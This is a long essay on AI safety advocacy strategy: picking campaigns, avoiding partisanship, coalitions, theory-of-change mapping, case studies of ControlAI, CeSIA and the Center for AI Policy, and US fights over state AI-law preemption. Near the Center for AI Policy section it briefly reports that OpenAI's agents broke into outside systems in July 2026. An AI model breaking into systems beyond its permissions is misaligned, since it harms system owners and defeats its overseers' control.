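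One group could not usefully adopt all eleven policies, for the reasons the threshold example gives. Eleven groups could adopt one each, but advocates have no central office to assign them. Green-Lowe worked on coordinating American AI safety groups and found it only somewhat helpful. The groups had different funders, principles and interests, and sharing their plans did not lead them to choose a common task. A group should therefore not assume that others will join a fight just because it is the most important one. It needs a specific promise from them, such as two lobbyists for the month before a vote. Funders who support several groups can probably do more, because they can see which campaigns are half funded and pay to finish them.

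The climate movement has managed a looser division of labour. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, describes it in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Some groups changed how the public thinks about climate change, while others ran local campaigns, pressed energy companies as shareholders or worked to elect green candidates. They disagreed about a lot, but all wanted to slow and reverse global warming. Rogers wonders whether groups concerned about AI could ever settle on one goal. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents opposing a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence do not currently share one.

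Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, in which a small group lobbied Parliament while popular support grew outside it. That approach worked, but too slowly for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. Twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the law against the slave trade, and slavery lasted about three decades more.

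### Causes unrelated to the risk

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* asks readers to imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and starts an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, people will wonder how serious the threat can be if she has so much attention to spare, and they may start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

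The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since advocates want governments to regulate companies and sign treaties. It calls this "load-bearing" politics, as opposed to "hobby" politics, which includes advocates' opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. Hobby politics harms others in the movement as well as the advocate, because they all share the same credibility with outsiders. An advocate who argues about immigration may make a colleague's next meeting with a senator harder.

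Climate change is the essay's main example. Campaigners had a universal message about protecting the planet for their children, but the policies threatened particular industries, which spent decades presenting climate as a left-wing issue. Regulation and international cooperation also appealed to the left already. According to the essay, activists then made things worse by speaking out on every other cause, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate came as part of a package they disliked. It recommends three rules for AI safety:

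- organisations should take no positions outside AI safety and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety;
- people should keep other causes to themselves more strictly the more public their safety role is;
- the movement should deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One argued that the left is the natural ally because it has wanted to restrain AI for years, while the right mostly talks about beating China. This reader thought the movement had, by avoiding the left, encouraged safety-minded people to join AI companies and help them race. The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't believe it could be powerful enough to be dangerous. The author also named Republicans who have worried publicly about AI, including Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis, and pointed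 out that their party holds power.

Another reader applied the argument to two activists. After Greta Thunberg turned to other causes, this reader was unsure whether she still considered climate change an existential threat. The reader had no such doubt about Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about almost everything, because he also posts about climate nearly every day. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that advocates who keep working visibly on the main danger can voice some other opinions without seeming to abandon it. The author answered that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause by communicating badly.

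A third objection was that many people in AI safety see these causes as one problem, a general failure of societies to coordinate. They may be right, but an organisation can still judge each campaign by how much it would reduce the risk from AI. If the effect of better zoning on that risk is too small to estimate, sharing an underlying problem with AI is no reason to campaign for it.

### How climate change became partisan

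When climate change first attracted political attention in the United States, voters in the two parties were about equally concerned, but they have since moved far apart. An article from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation that often criticises other environmentalists, attributes this partly to Democratic and liberal leaders, whose calls for climate action put Republican voters off.

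*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism going back to 1986 and used software to analyse party leaders' statements in the news. When Democratic leaders spoke up more for climate science, Republican voters became more sceptical. Big Think reports that the statements came before the changes in opinion. Merkley and Stecula also showed about 3,000 Americans a statement on the scientific consensus together with a message from a Democratic or Republican politician, and again found signs of a backlash. A single message in an online survey is very different from twenty years of news, but the two methods gave similar results.

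Conservatives' doubts about global warming are easier to explain if they picked them up from politicians than if they distrust science in general. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared their views on two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution.

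Researchers disagree about how much the fossil-fuel industry contributed. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula say there is relatively little evidence that industry misinformation directly reached or meaningfully influenced the public. But the industry could have had an indirect effect by persuading Republican politicians and conservative research groups. Many Republican voters also live in places that depend on coal, oil or gas, so they had their own reasons to oppose the policies.

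This research suggests that voters judge an issue by who promotes it, which is a good reason to find champions in both parties. But none of these studies tested whether activists' opinions on other subjects made any difference. The Democratic leaders in Merkley and Stecula's data were talking about climate change, so a movement that had never mentioned another cause could have met the same backlash. The essay's third rule therefore has more evidence than the other two, which rest mainly on common sense.

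In a working paper for the Tinbergen Institute, Magnus finds that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate much more than the media do. If so, a pastor or union official who brings up a risk may matter more than a senator on television.

Polarisation hurt climate advocates mainly by delaying legislation. A bill to limit greenhouse gases passed the House in 2009 with a few Republican votes but failed in the Senate in 2010. The next major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed in 2022 with no Republican votes. Advocates had waited twelve years for Democrats to hold the presidency and both chambers and to agree among themselves. In 2025, a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits. Advocates for a partisan cause can still win, but they may have to wait a long time and then defend the win after the next change of power.

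AI safety has already had one partisan setback. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on their testing, and President Trump revoked it. Green-Lowe thinks advocates were careless to push for an order that only one party supported. Other advocates reply that Congress was not going to act and time seemed short. Republican opposition after the order fits the research on party leaders, since people could tell it was Biden's policy without knowing advocates' views on other issues, such as housing. The damage does not look permanent. In 2025, Green-Lowe found Republican staff open to reducing catastrophic risks, and a year later members of both parties sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

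His remedies take little effort. He would endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, hire staff from whichever party the office lacks, and check open letters for insults to either side. He estimates that a well-meaning advocate needs about four hours of training to stop using examples that put off half the audience, such as global warming and COVID.

### Alliances over children, jobs and data centres

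Groups that fear extinction are small, and other people who are worried about AI can offer them supporters and money. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts it with a petition from about the same time against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. The project did not go ahead. Signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But the essay also cites a randomised experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. That could change, because, as *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* points out, ChatGPT came out only in 2022 and most people have hardly had time to get used to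 it.

Child safety has brought conservatives with large budgets into the push for AI regulation. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of conservative groups and campaigners for children's online safety, launched in March 2026 (Axios, *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026). It plans to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to Mitchell's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026). Such coalitions have also won policy fights. In 2025, one helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws.

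A group that joins a larger partner loses some control over what the two demand. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill defines neither "safe" nor "effective" and contains nothing on how to reach an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Environmental and labour groups have many more members than safety groups, so sponsors forced to compromise would have little reason to protect the safety provisions.

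Transformer still does not reject such alliances, because they may be the only way to get existential risk considered in the current political climate. One reader added that nobody suspects Sanders of advertising AI when he talks about existential risk, and that his attention to environmental concerns helps him come across as sincere. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

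In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues against a broad movement, mainly because it would be too inflexible. People join a movement for a specific demand and feel betrayed when it changes, but useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would by now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety has no such measure, so the movement could easily drift toward its members' more familiar grievances against technology companies.

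He prefers several narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Narrow groups are harder to take over, and a mistake by one does less harm to the rest. His argument is weaker against alliances over a single bill than against a permanent movement, because the partners don't have to agree on anything after the vote. PauseAI's American branch has tried to keep control in another way, by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions.

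A rough calculation can show how much control a group can give up before an alliance stops helping it. Suppose an AI audit bill has a 10 percent chance of passing with safety groups alone and a 25 percent chance with child-safety groups as partners, but the partners might trade the audits away for protections for children. If the chance of that trade is 50 percent, the alliance gives the group a 12.5 percent chance of an audit law, slightly better than it would have without the partners. If the chance is above 60 percent, the group does better without them. A law without audits could still protect children, but a group that exists to prevent extinction should not count that as its own success.

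Partners also care about who funds a group. Some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, a cross-party group campaigning on AI, of being a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists created to win over the right. Dossier is a hostile partisan newsletter, so the article illustrates this kind of attack but is poor evidence that the accusation is true. Leicht had predicted such attacks in 2025, and feared that officials would dismiss even spontaneous public concern about AI if they could trace part of it to a few donors. A group can limit the damage by disclosing its funding before it joins an alliance.

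### Accepting or refusing a new fight

Invitations to join campaigns tend to arrive when a group is busy, so it helps to agree on some rules beforehand:

1. Refuse a new fight if it would take money or staff from a current one that is still below its threshold.
2. Before accepting, name the person who will do the work and what he or she will stop doing.
3. Prefer a fight that shares a committee, a sponsor or a text with one the group already has.
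4. Find out what others are spending, and consider finishing a half-funded campaign before starting a new one.
5. Look for a sponsor from each party, and treat the lack of one as a cost.
6. Take no position as an organisation on a subject where a win would not measurably reduce the risk.
7. Join alliances one bill at a time, with the demand in writing and a list of the clauses whose removal would make the group leave.

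Suppose a group with $1 million and five staff is campaigning for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. An environmental coalition asks it to endorse a moratorium on data centres. The group should refuse, because it would need new contacts and make new opponents, and a moratorium would do little to stop anyone from ordering a dangerous virus. It should also refuse if a children's charity invites it to support a bill on chatbots, however good the bill is. If a senator's office offers to put a screening clause into the annual defence bill, the group should accept, because it already has the text and one person could probably negotiate without leaving the main campaign.

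## Writing and testing a theory of change

Once a group has accepted a fight, it needs a theory of change, which is a written account of how its meetings, drafts and articles will lead to the decision it wants, and how that decision will reduce the risk. Scott Cummings and Deborah Rhode, whose research Bliss cites, observed that few public-interest law organisations have an explicit one. Without it, staff can work on the same campaign for months while expecting it to succeed in different ways, and if it fails they will struggle to tell which part went wrong.

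### Working back from the outcome

The usual method, which evaluators call backward mapping, is to start with the outcome and ask what would have to happen just before it, then just before that, until the answer is something the group can do this month. People who start with their current activities instead can nearly always find a story in which those activities matter. For example, an organisation that publishes reports will tend to conclude that officials need more reports.

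The Legal Priorities Project, the group of lawyers that Bliss observed, drew a map of this kind. It put a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded" at the top. An internal report admitted that this goal was far too vague to guide decisions, but said it helped staff connect every later step to the organisation's purpose. In one chain on the map, policymakers know about and value research on existential risk. To achieve this, the group would first get to know the organisations already doing policy outreach, then build relationships with policymakers and encourage people connected with the group to take policy jobs.

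Because the staff derived each near-term goal from a higher one, they had to be willing to drop their daily work if a higher goal changed. But the chain has a gap near the top, where the map doesn't specify which decision should change or who would make it. A policymaker can value research on existential risk and never decide anything differently because of it. This level of detail may be enough for a group that mainly does research, but a campaign for a law needs more.

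The table maps a campaign for a law that would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. It lists the last step first. On a real map, the second column would contain people's names wherever possible.

| What has to happen | Who must act | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers refuse dangerous orders | Suppliers' screening staff | Their software recognises disguised sequences |
| The government catches suppliers that don't screen | Commerce Department inspectors | Congress gives the department money for test orders |
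| Congress passes the law | Party leaders who decide what goes into the annual defence bill | Nobody powerful objects to the clause |
| The committee chair backs the clause | The chair, advised by one senior aide | The chair sees some benefit for her state or party |
| Suppliers ask the chair for a law | The heads of two or three companies | They want their competitors to bear the same cost |

The assumptions deserve the most attention because errors in them can go unnoticed. The first is already doubtful, since 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the disguised influenza fragments that MIT researchers ordered. It helps to write each assumption as a claim that a named person will do something for a stated reason. Somebody can check "The chair will back this because two suppliers employ people in her state" with a few phone calls, which isn't possible with an assumption like "We will build political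 will."

### Looking for other routes

A first theory of change usually includes only the way to change policy that its writers know best. *Pathways for Change* (2013), by Sarah Stachowiak, an evaluator at the consulting firm ORS Impact, describes ten theories from political science, psychology and other fields that can suggest alternatives. Five concern how policy changes in general, including Kingdon's policy windows and Baumgartner and Jones's long periods of stability. Of the other three general theories, coalition theory holds that people with the same core beliefs coordinate for a decade or more and change policy when their side gains power. According to power politics, a few people make the important decisions, so advocates need access to them. Regime theory is similar, but the power lies with an informal network of officials, businesses and others that advocates have to join.

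The other five theories concern tactics. Advocates may change how people understand an issue, get it into the news, organise the people it affects, or encourage supporters to see themselves as a group. According to the tenth theory, diffusion, an idea spreads once respected people have adopted it.

These theories recommend different first steps. Someone who believes in power politics would spend the first $100,000 on getting to know the committee chair's aide, while someone who believes in organising would spend it on finding constituents to call the chair. The state AI laws look like an example of diffusion, because New York borrowed much of its text from California and Illinois and then added audits. A group that accepted that explanation would look for the next state that others tend to copy. Stachowiak's list doesn't show which theory fits a particular fight, but reading it makes a group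 aware that it is choosing one.

*The Advocacy Strategy Framework* (2015), by Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation, offers a simpler check. It places advocacy on a grid by audience and by the change sought in that audience. The audience can be the public, decision-makers, or the people who influence decision-makers, and the change can be becoming aware of an issue, becoming willing to act on it, or acting. This version of the grid uses examples from the DNA campaign.

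| Audience | Awareness | Will | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Voters read that a stranger can order virus parts by post | Some of them come to think it matters enough to do something | They call their senator |
| Influencers | Supplier companies learn about the bill | They decide it would help them | They write to the committee |
| Decision-makers | The chair's aide hears a briefing | The chair tells her staff she wants the bill | She schedules a vote |

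A group can mark its activities on the grid and look for empty squares. If all its activities are in the first column and the outcome it wants is in the last, either another organisation is doing the work in between or nobody is.

### Multiplying the links

The DNA map has five links. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is only 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

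A second route helps a good deal if it is independent of the first. If two independent routes each have a 17 percent chance of success, the probability that both fail is 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 31 percent. But real routes are seldom independent. A campaign through Congress and one through a federal agency may both depend on the president, the same few donors or the same reading of what officials care about. Suppose neither route can work unless the president accepts the policy, and there is a one in four chance that he will. A route with a 17 percent chance overall must then have a 67 percent chance if he accepts. If two such routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 22 percent, so the second route adds five or six percentage points instead of fourteen.

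The multiplication also helps a group decide where to work. If four links each have a 90 percent chance of success and the fifth has 26 percent, the product is again 0.17. Raising the weak link by ten points brings the product to 0.24, while raising a strong link by ten points, which makes it certain, brings it only to 0.19. Staff often prefer to work on the strong links because they are good at that work, which is partly why those links are strong.

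Long chains can also make success look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, suggested a 50 percent chance for each, and arrived at about 2 percent. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so the later chances should have been higher. Likewise, a committee chair who backs a bill despite strong opposition has probably already counted votes with her party's leaders, which makes the bill more likely to pass later votes. A group should estimate the chance of each link assuming the earlier ones have held, and should remember that the outcome could also come about in ways the chain leaves out.

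### Two campaigns aimed at legislators and officials

ControlAI's theory of change is short. Its staff brief legislators individually on the danger from superintelligence, ask each to support a public statement, and expect the growing list of names to make a law politically possible. In May 2025 it reported having briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. That December the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included MPs, peers, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One man ran ControlAI's Canadian campaign, which followed the same plan and led to parliamentary hearings.

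The first links therefore seem fairly strong, although legislators who agree to a meeting may already be worried. To find out cheaply how much its briefings add, ControlAI could list 100 legislators it has not met, choose 50 at random to brief first, and compare how many in each half sign over the next three months.

The weakest step in this theory of change is the one from signatures to legislation. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had still not introduced a bill. The signatures of a hundred legislators had not been enough to make ministers keep that promise. Legislators risk little by signing, and few of the signatories control the government's timetable. The next briefings should probably go to the people who do, or to signatories willing to use some of their influence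 to push for an amendment.

The French think tank CeSIA works more with ministries and international bodies. Its head sets out his model in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, where each official moves through four levels:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem;
- Level 1: is convinced that AI poses an existential risk;
- Level 2: actively pushes for safety;
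- Level 3: does so alone or at some cost.

He tries to reach the hundred or so people who set the direction of AI policy and the thousand around them, including advisers, leading journalists and the staff who draft and enforce laws. He argues that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers', so it makes little sense to try to reach only those at the top.

He thinks the weakest links are the earliest ones. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were not even at Level 0, and he found one government whose officials in charge of AI did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). One of the people Bliss interviewed similarly guessed that 99.5 percent of policymakers don't seriously think humans could go extinct in the next hundred years. Both figures are guesses by people whose job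 is to raise awareness, and who may notice ignorance more than other obstacles.

The counts from the American Congress suggest a different weak link. Getting members to take politically risky action looks harder than getting them to talk. The CeSIA essay reports that about 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and that the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, all 535 would have done so in under two years. Growth will surely slow, but awareness seems to be rising anyway, while only about three members have reached Level 3. Some of the 40 started talking recently and may yet go further.

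A reader of the essay suggested a ladder of eight steps, and the essay's author agreed to it. The new version distinguishes between officials who are privately worried, those who have said so in public, and those who have acted at least once to reduce the risk. Outsiders can observe the last two groups, which makes the model easier to test. ControlAI's signatories would be on the fifth step.

Both campaigns rely on conversations, and a single conversation has very little effect. The estimate that doorstep conversations move voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations matches a 2020 study in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman sent canvassers to talk with 6,869 American voters. The effect lasted at least four months, but in an experiment on attitudes to immigrants it appeared only when canvasser and voter exchanged personal stories without judging each other. Conversations that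 consisted only of arguments had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for advocates who rely on arguments alone when they brief officials. However, voters usually have settled opinions about immigration, and an official who has never heard of a risk may be easier to persuade.

CeSIA's answer is repetition, because its head expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. He criticises funders who treat a second group in the same building as wasteful duplication. Repetition seems sensible, but the research he cites concerns advertising and how news coverage affects what the public thinks is important, and advertising researchers still disagree about how many exposures are enough. His own experience is mixed. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI-assisted hacking in 2026, the officials he met became interested in cyberattacks,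 but their interest mostly did not extend to other risks, and many asked whether it was just hype.

### Judging advocates instead of plans

The political scientist Steven Teles and the writer Mark Schmitt doubt that maps like these help funders much. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), they argue that politics is too unpredictable for a funder to judge a campaign by whether it followed its plan or won. An election or a scandal can make an excellent campaign fail or a poor one succeed. Opponents also adapt to successful tactics, so one that worked last year may fail this year. An advocate who keeps to a two-year plan under these conditions is probably doing a bad job.

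"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) concludes that funders should judge the advocates themselves. A good organisation notices changes early, has the trust of people who matter, and revises its strategy quickly. Funders can assess these qualities by asking well-placed people in the field and comparing their accounts, as an intelligence analyst would. They should also support several organisations and judge them as a group, since some will fail even if every grant was sensible.

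Teles's earlier history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), gives a good example. In the 1970s, American businesses paid for conservative law firms that were meant to win cases but achieved little. Donors later supported law professors and the Federalist Society, a group founded by students in 1982 that eventually helped supply a generation of judges. A funder who demanded measurable progress every two years might well have stopped paying for this work.

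The argument is strong against maps that funders treat as contracts, but weaker against maps that a group uses to find its own mistakes. A group that writes down its prediction that a committee chair will respond to suppliers in her state can still change course when she ignores them, and the written record makes the failure harder to explain away. Judging people has its own dangers. A funder who relies on reputation will tend to support people whom other funders already know, and a group whose reputation falls may never learn why. Choosing people for their charm and good contacts also does little to guard against a false assumption that everyone in the field shares.

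A reasonable compromise is for funders to ask for the map but pay most attention to how the group has revised it. If the map hasn't changed in two years, the group probably hasn't looked at it.

### Early indicators

Most campaigns take years, so a group needs signs of progress before the vote. Changes in other people's behaviour are better indicators than counts of meetings and reports, which are easy to collect but measure the group's own effort. For example, an aide might ask for draft text, a company might sign a letter it had earlier refused to sign, or a legislator might raise the issue at a hearing without being prompted. Evaluators sometimes interview influential people about policy in general, without first telling them which issue is being evaluated, and count how many bring it up themselves.

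An indicator is useful only if success and failure would produce different readings. Suppose a group thinks its campaign has a 50 percent chance of being on course. If it is on course, there is an 80 percent chance of a hearing within a year, and if it isn't, there is still a 40 percent chance. A hearing would raise the group's confidence to 67 percent, and no hearing would lower it to 25 percent. A friendly meeting is much less informative. If officials are polite to 95 percent of campaigns that are on course and 90 percent of those that aren't, a polite reception would raise the group's confidence only to about 51 percent.

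The staff should write these expectations down, with dates, before the campaign starts. In its internal documents, the Legal Priorities Project makes a similar case for specific measures of performance, so that staff can see where practice differs from theory and revise the map. It also recognises that a lost lawsuit can teach the public about a problem or attract money and recruits. Because almost any group can find such a benefit after a defeat, it should count only if the group predicted it and can measure it.

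### Dividing the credit

When a law passes, several groups usually claim credit for it, and each may be partly right. The CeSIA essay quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on existential risk, who explains that many recent successes came from years of partly visible work, and that officials are sometimes persuaded because independent groups tell them the same thing.

Suppose a bill has a 10 percent chance of passing with no campaign, 20 percent if either of two groups works on it alone, and 50 percent if both do. Each group can truthfully say that the bill's chance would have been 30 percentage points lower without its work. Together they would be claiming 60 points, although the two campaigns raised the chance by only 40. A fairer method averages what each group adds when it comes first, 10 points, and what it adds when it comes second, 30 points. Each group then gets 20 points, and the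 shares add up to the correct total of 40. Economists call this share the Shapley value.

A funder can use the fair share to compare past results, but not to decide what to do next. If the other group is certain to campaign, joining it adds 30 points, which is the number to compare with other uses of the money. Dated drafts make the credit easier to divide. Interviews with legislative staff after the vote help more, particularly if someone outside the group conducts them.

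### When to withdraw

A group should decide what would make it leave a fight before it starts. After a year, its staff will have friends on the committee and jobs that depend on the campaign, and every setback will seem temporary. For the DNA campaign, the written conditions might be these:

- no supplier will ask for the law publicly within six months;
- no member of the majority party will sponsor it within a year;
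- the committee removes test orders by inspectors, and the sponsors accept this;
- another group with better contacts takes over the campaign.

The third condition matters because a bill's chances of passing can improve even as changes make it less worthwhile. Meeting one of these conditions shouldn't automatically lead the group to withdraw. If a supplier promises its letter for next month, the group has a good reason to wait, but it should write down the new date. Two reviews a year are probably enough for most campaigns. A group that withdraws can still keep the text up to date, tell its allies honestly why it is leaving, and hand its contacts to whoever stays.

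### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to its launch announcement. It aimed to persuade Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI models and to create a government office that could block a model whose audit was inadequate.

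Green-Lowe, its director, set out the theory of change in a public fundraising appeal in May 2025. The group would make its proposals familiar to congressional staff, so that when a disaster or a mass movement pushed Congress to act, legislators would have a plan they understood and advisers they trusted. He did not expect Congress to act in any particular year. He thought the movement had missed one such chance in the spring of 2023, when warnings from prominent AI researchers and executives alarmed Congress, but safety advocates had no bill or network to offer.

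In less than two years, with an average of about six full-time-equivalent staff, the group held 406 meetings with congressional offices, put on 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover only about 50 people, roughly eight times each, so the group would have repeated its message often but reached only a small part of Congress.

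Fewer of the indicators depended on other people's decisions. Three fairly senior offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, for example to strengthen a safety office's powers. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He could not name the offices without breaking their confidence, so outsiders can't check whether they accepted the edits. Three other offices quoted the group's support in press releases. The group was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million bill to develop checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. That is decent evidence that nobody else would have done the same work, but not that the endorsement made any difference.

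In 2024, several donors gave the Center for AI Policy six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. When Green-Lowe published his appeal, the group had about $150,000 left, against a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year. He saw no sensible way to cut back, since two lobbyists were already covering 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. That June, the group stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review important federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

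Green-Lowe listed eight funders and donors that had turned the group down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. By his account, none offered a specific criticism. Some said that other opportunities looked better or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. Manifund was also on his list, but one of its staff replied that it had not previously spoken with the group and was willing to pass on grants. The others do not seem to have published their reasons.

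A former employee later wrote that the group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked a clear direction. Thomas Larsen, its co-founder and first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe explained that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought the group too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived. This was a serious criticism of the theory of change, which Larsen had helped write. Green-Lowe agreed that the group would probably fail, but thought a small chance of success was worth paying for.

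One major donor told him that it estimated how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing. That is close to the formula for a fight's value, but it suits this group badly because a plan to prepare for a crisis will look like a failure every year until the crisis comes. If the group and its donors had agreed in 2024 on other indicators, such as how many committee staff asked for its text unprompted, the donors would have had better evidence than rumour in 2025. The group might also have learned a year earlier that it was falling short.

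The map should also have included funding as a link, because the plan required somebody to pay $1.6 million a year until Congress became interested. The group had been mostly inactive for thirteen months by July 2026, when the kind of event it had been waiting for happened. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and members of Congress introduced bills within days.

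## Two American fights of 2025 and 2026: state AI laws and the congressional elections

In 2025 and 2026, American AI safety groups joined two fights much larger than a campaign for one bill. The first was over whether the federal government would stop states from regulating AI, and the second was over who would win the November 2026 congressional elections. Safety groups were minor partners in a broad coalition in the first, but were one of the two main sources of AI-related spending in the second.

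### The attempts to override state AI laws

Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause put no federal safety rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas changed it so that a state would have to suspend its AI laws to get a share of new broadband grant money. The Senate removed this moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

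Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but that also failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state AI laws wherever they conflicted.

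None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. But pressure from Washington may have worked in some states without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill, which would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a version that EPIC considers much weaker. But New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act shortly after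 the executive order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026.

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on developers of the most advanced models. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would allow state laws stricter than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

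State AI laws therefore still stood in early December 2026. The new Congress will meet in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

### One national rule or fifty

Technology companies want a single rule mainly because different state laws are expensive to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example from online safety. Some laws require a service to verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that small firms would suffer most and that some services might leave states where compliance was too hard.

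His association's economist counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, a figure that depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The number of bills is better evidence of a real problem than the savings estimate, although most of the 131 laws probably have nothing to do with the safety of advanced models.

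There is also a case for a national rule apart from compliance costs. A model that a company trains in Texas can harm people in Maine, and a federal agency can use intelligence that no state has. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

Supporters of state laws reply that states stepped in because Congress did nothing. A state can also try a rule on a small scale, and others can then copy it, as New York did with parts of California's law. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. In June 2026, he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, does not object to a national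 standard in itself, but he wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law.

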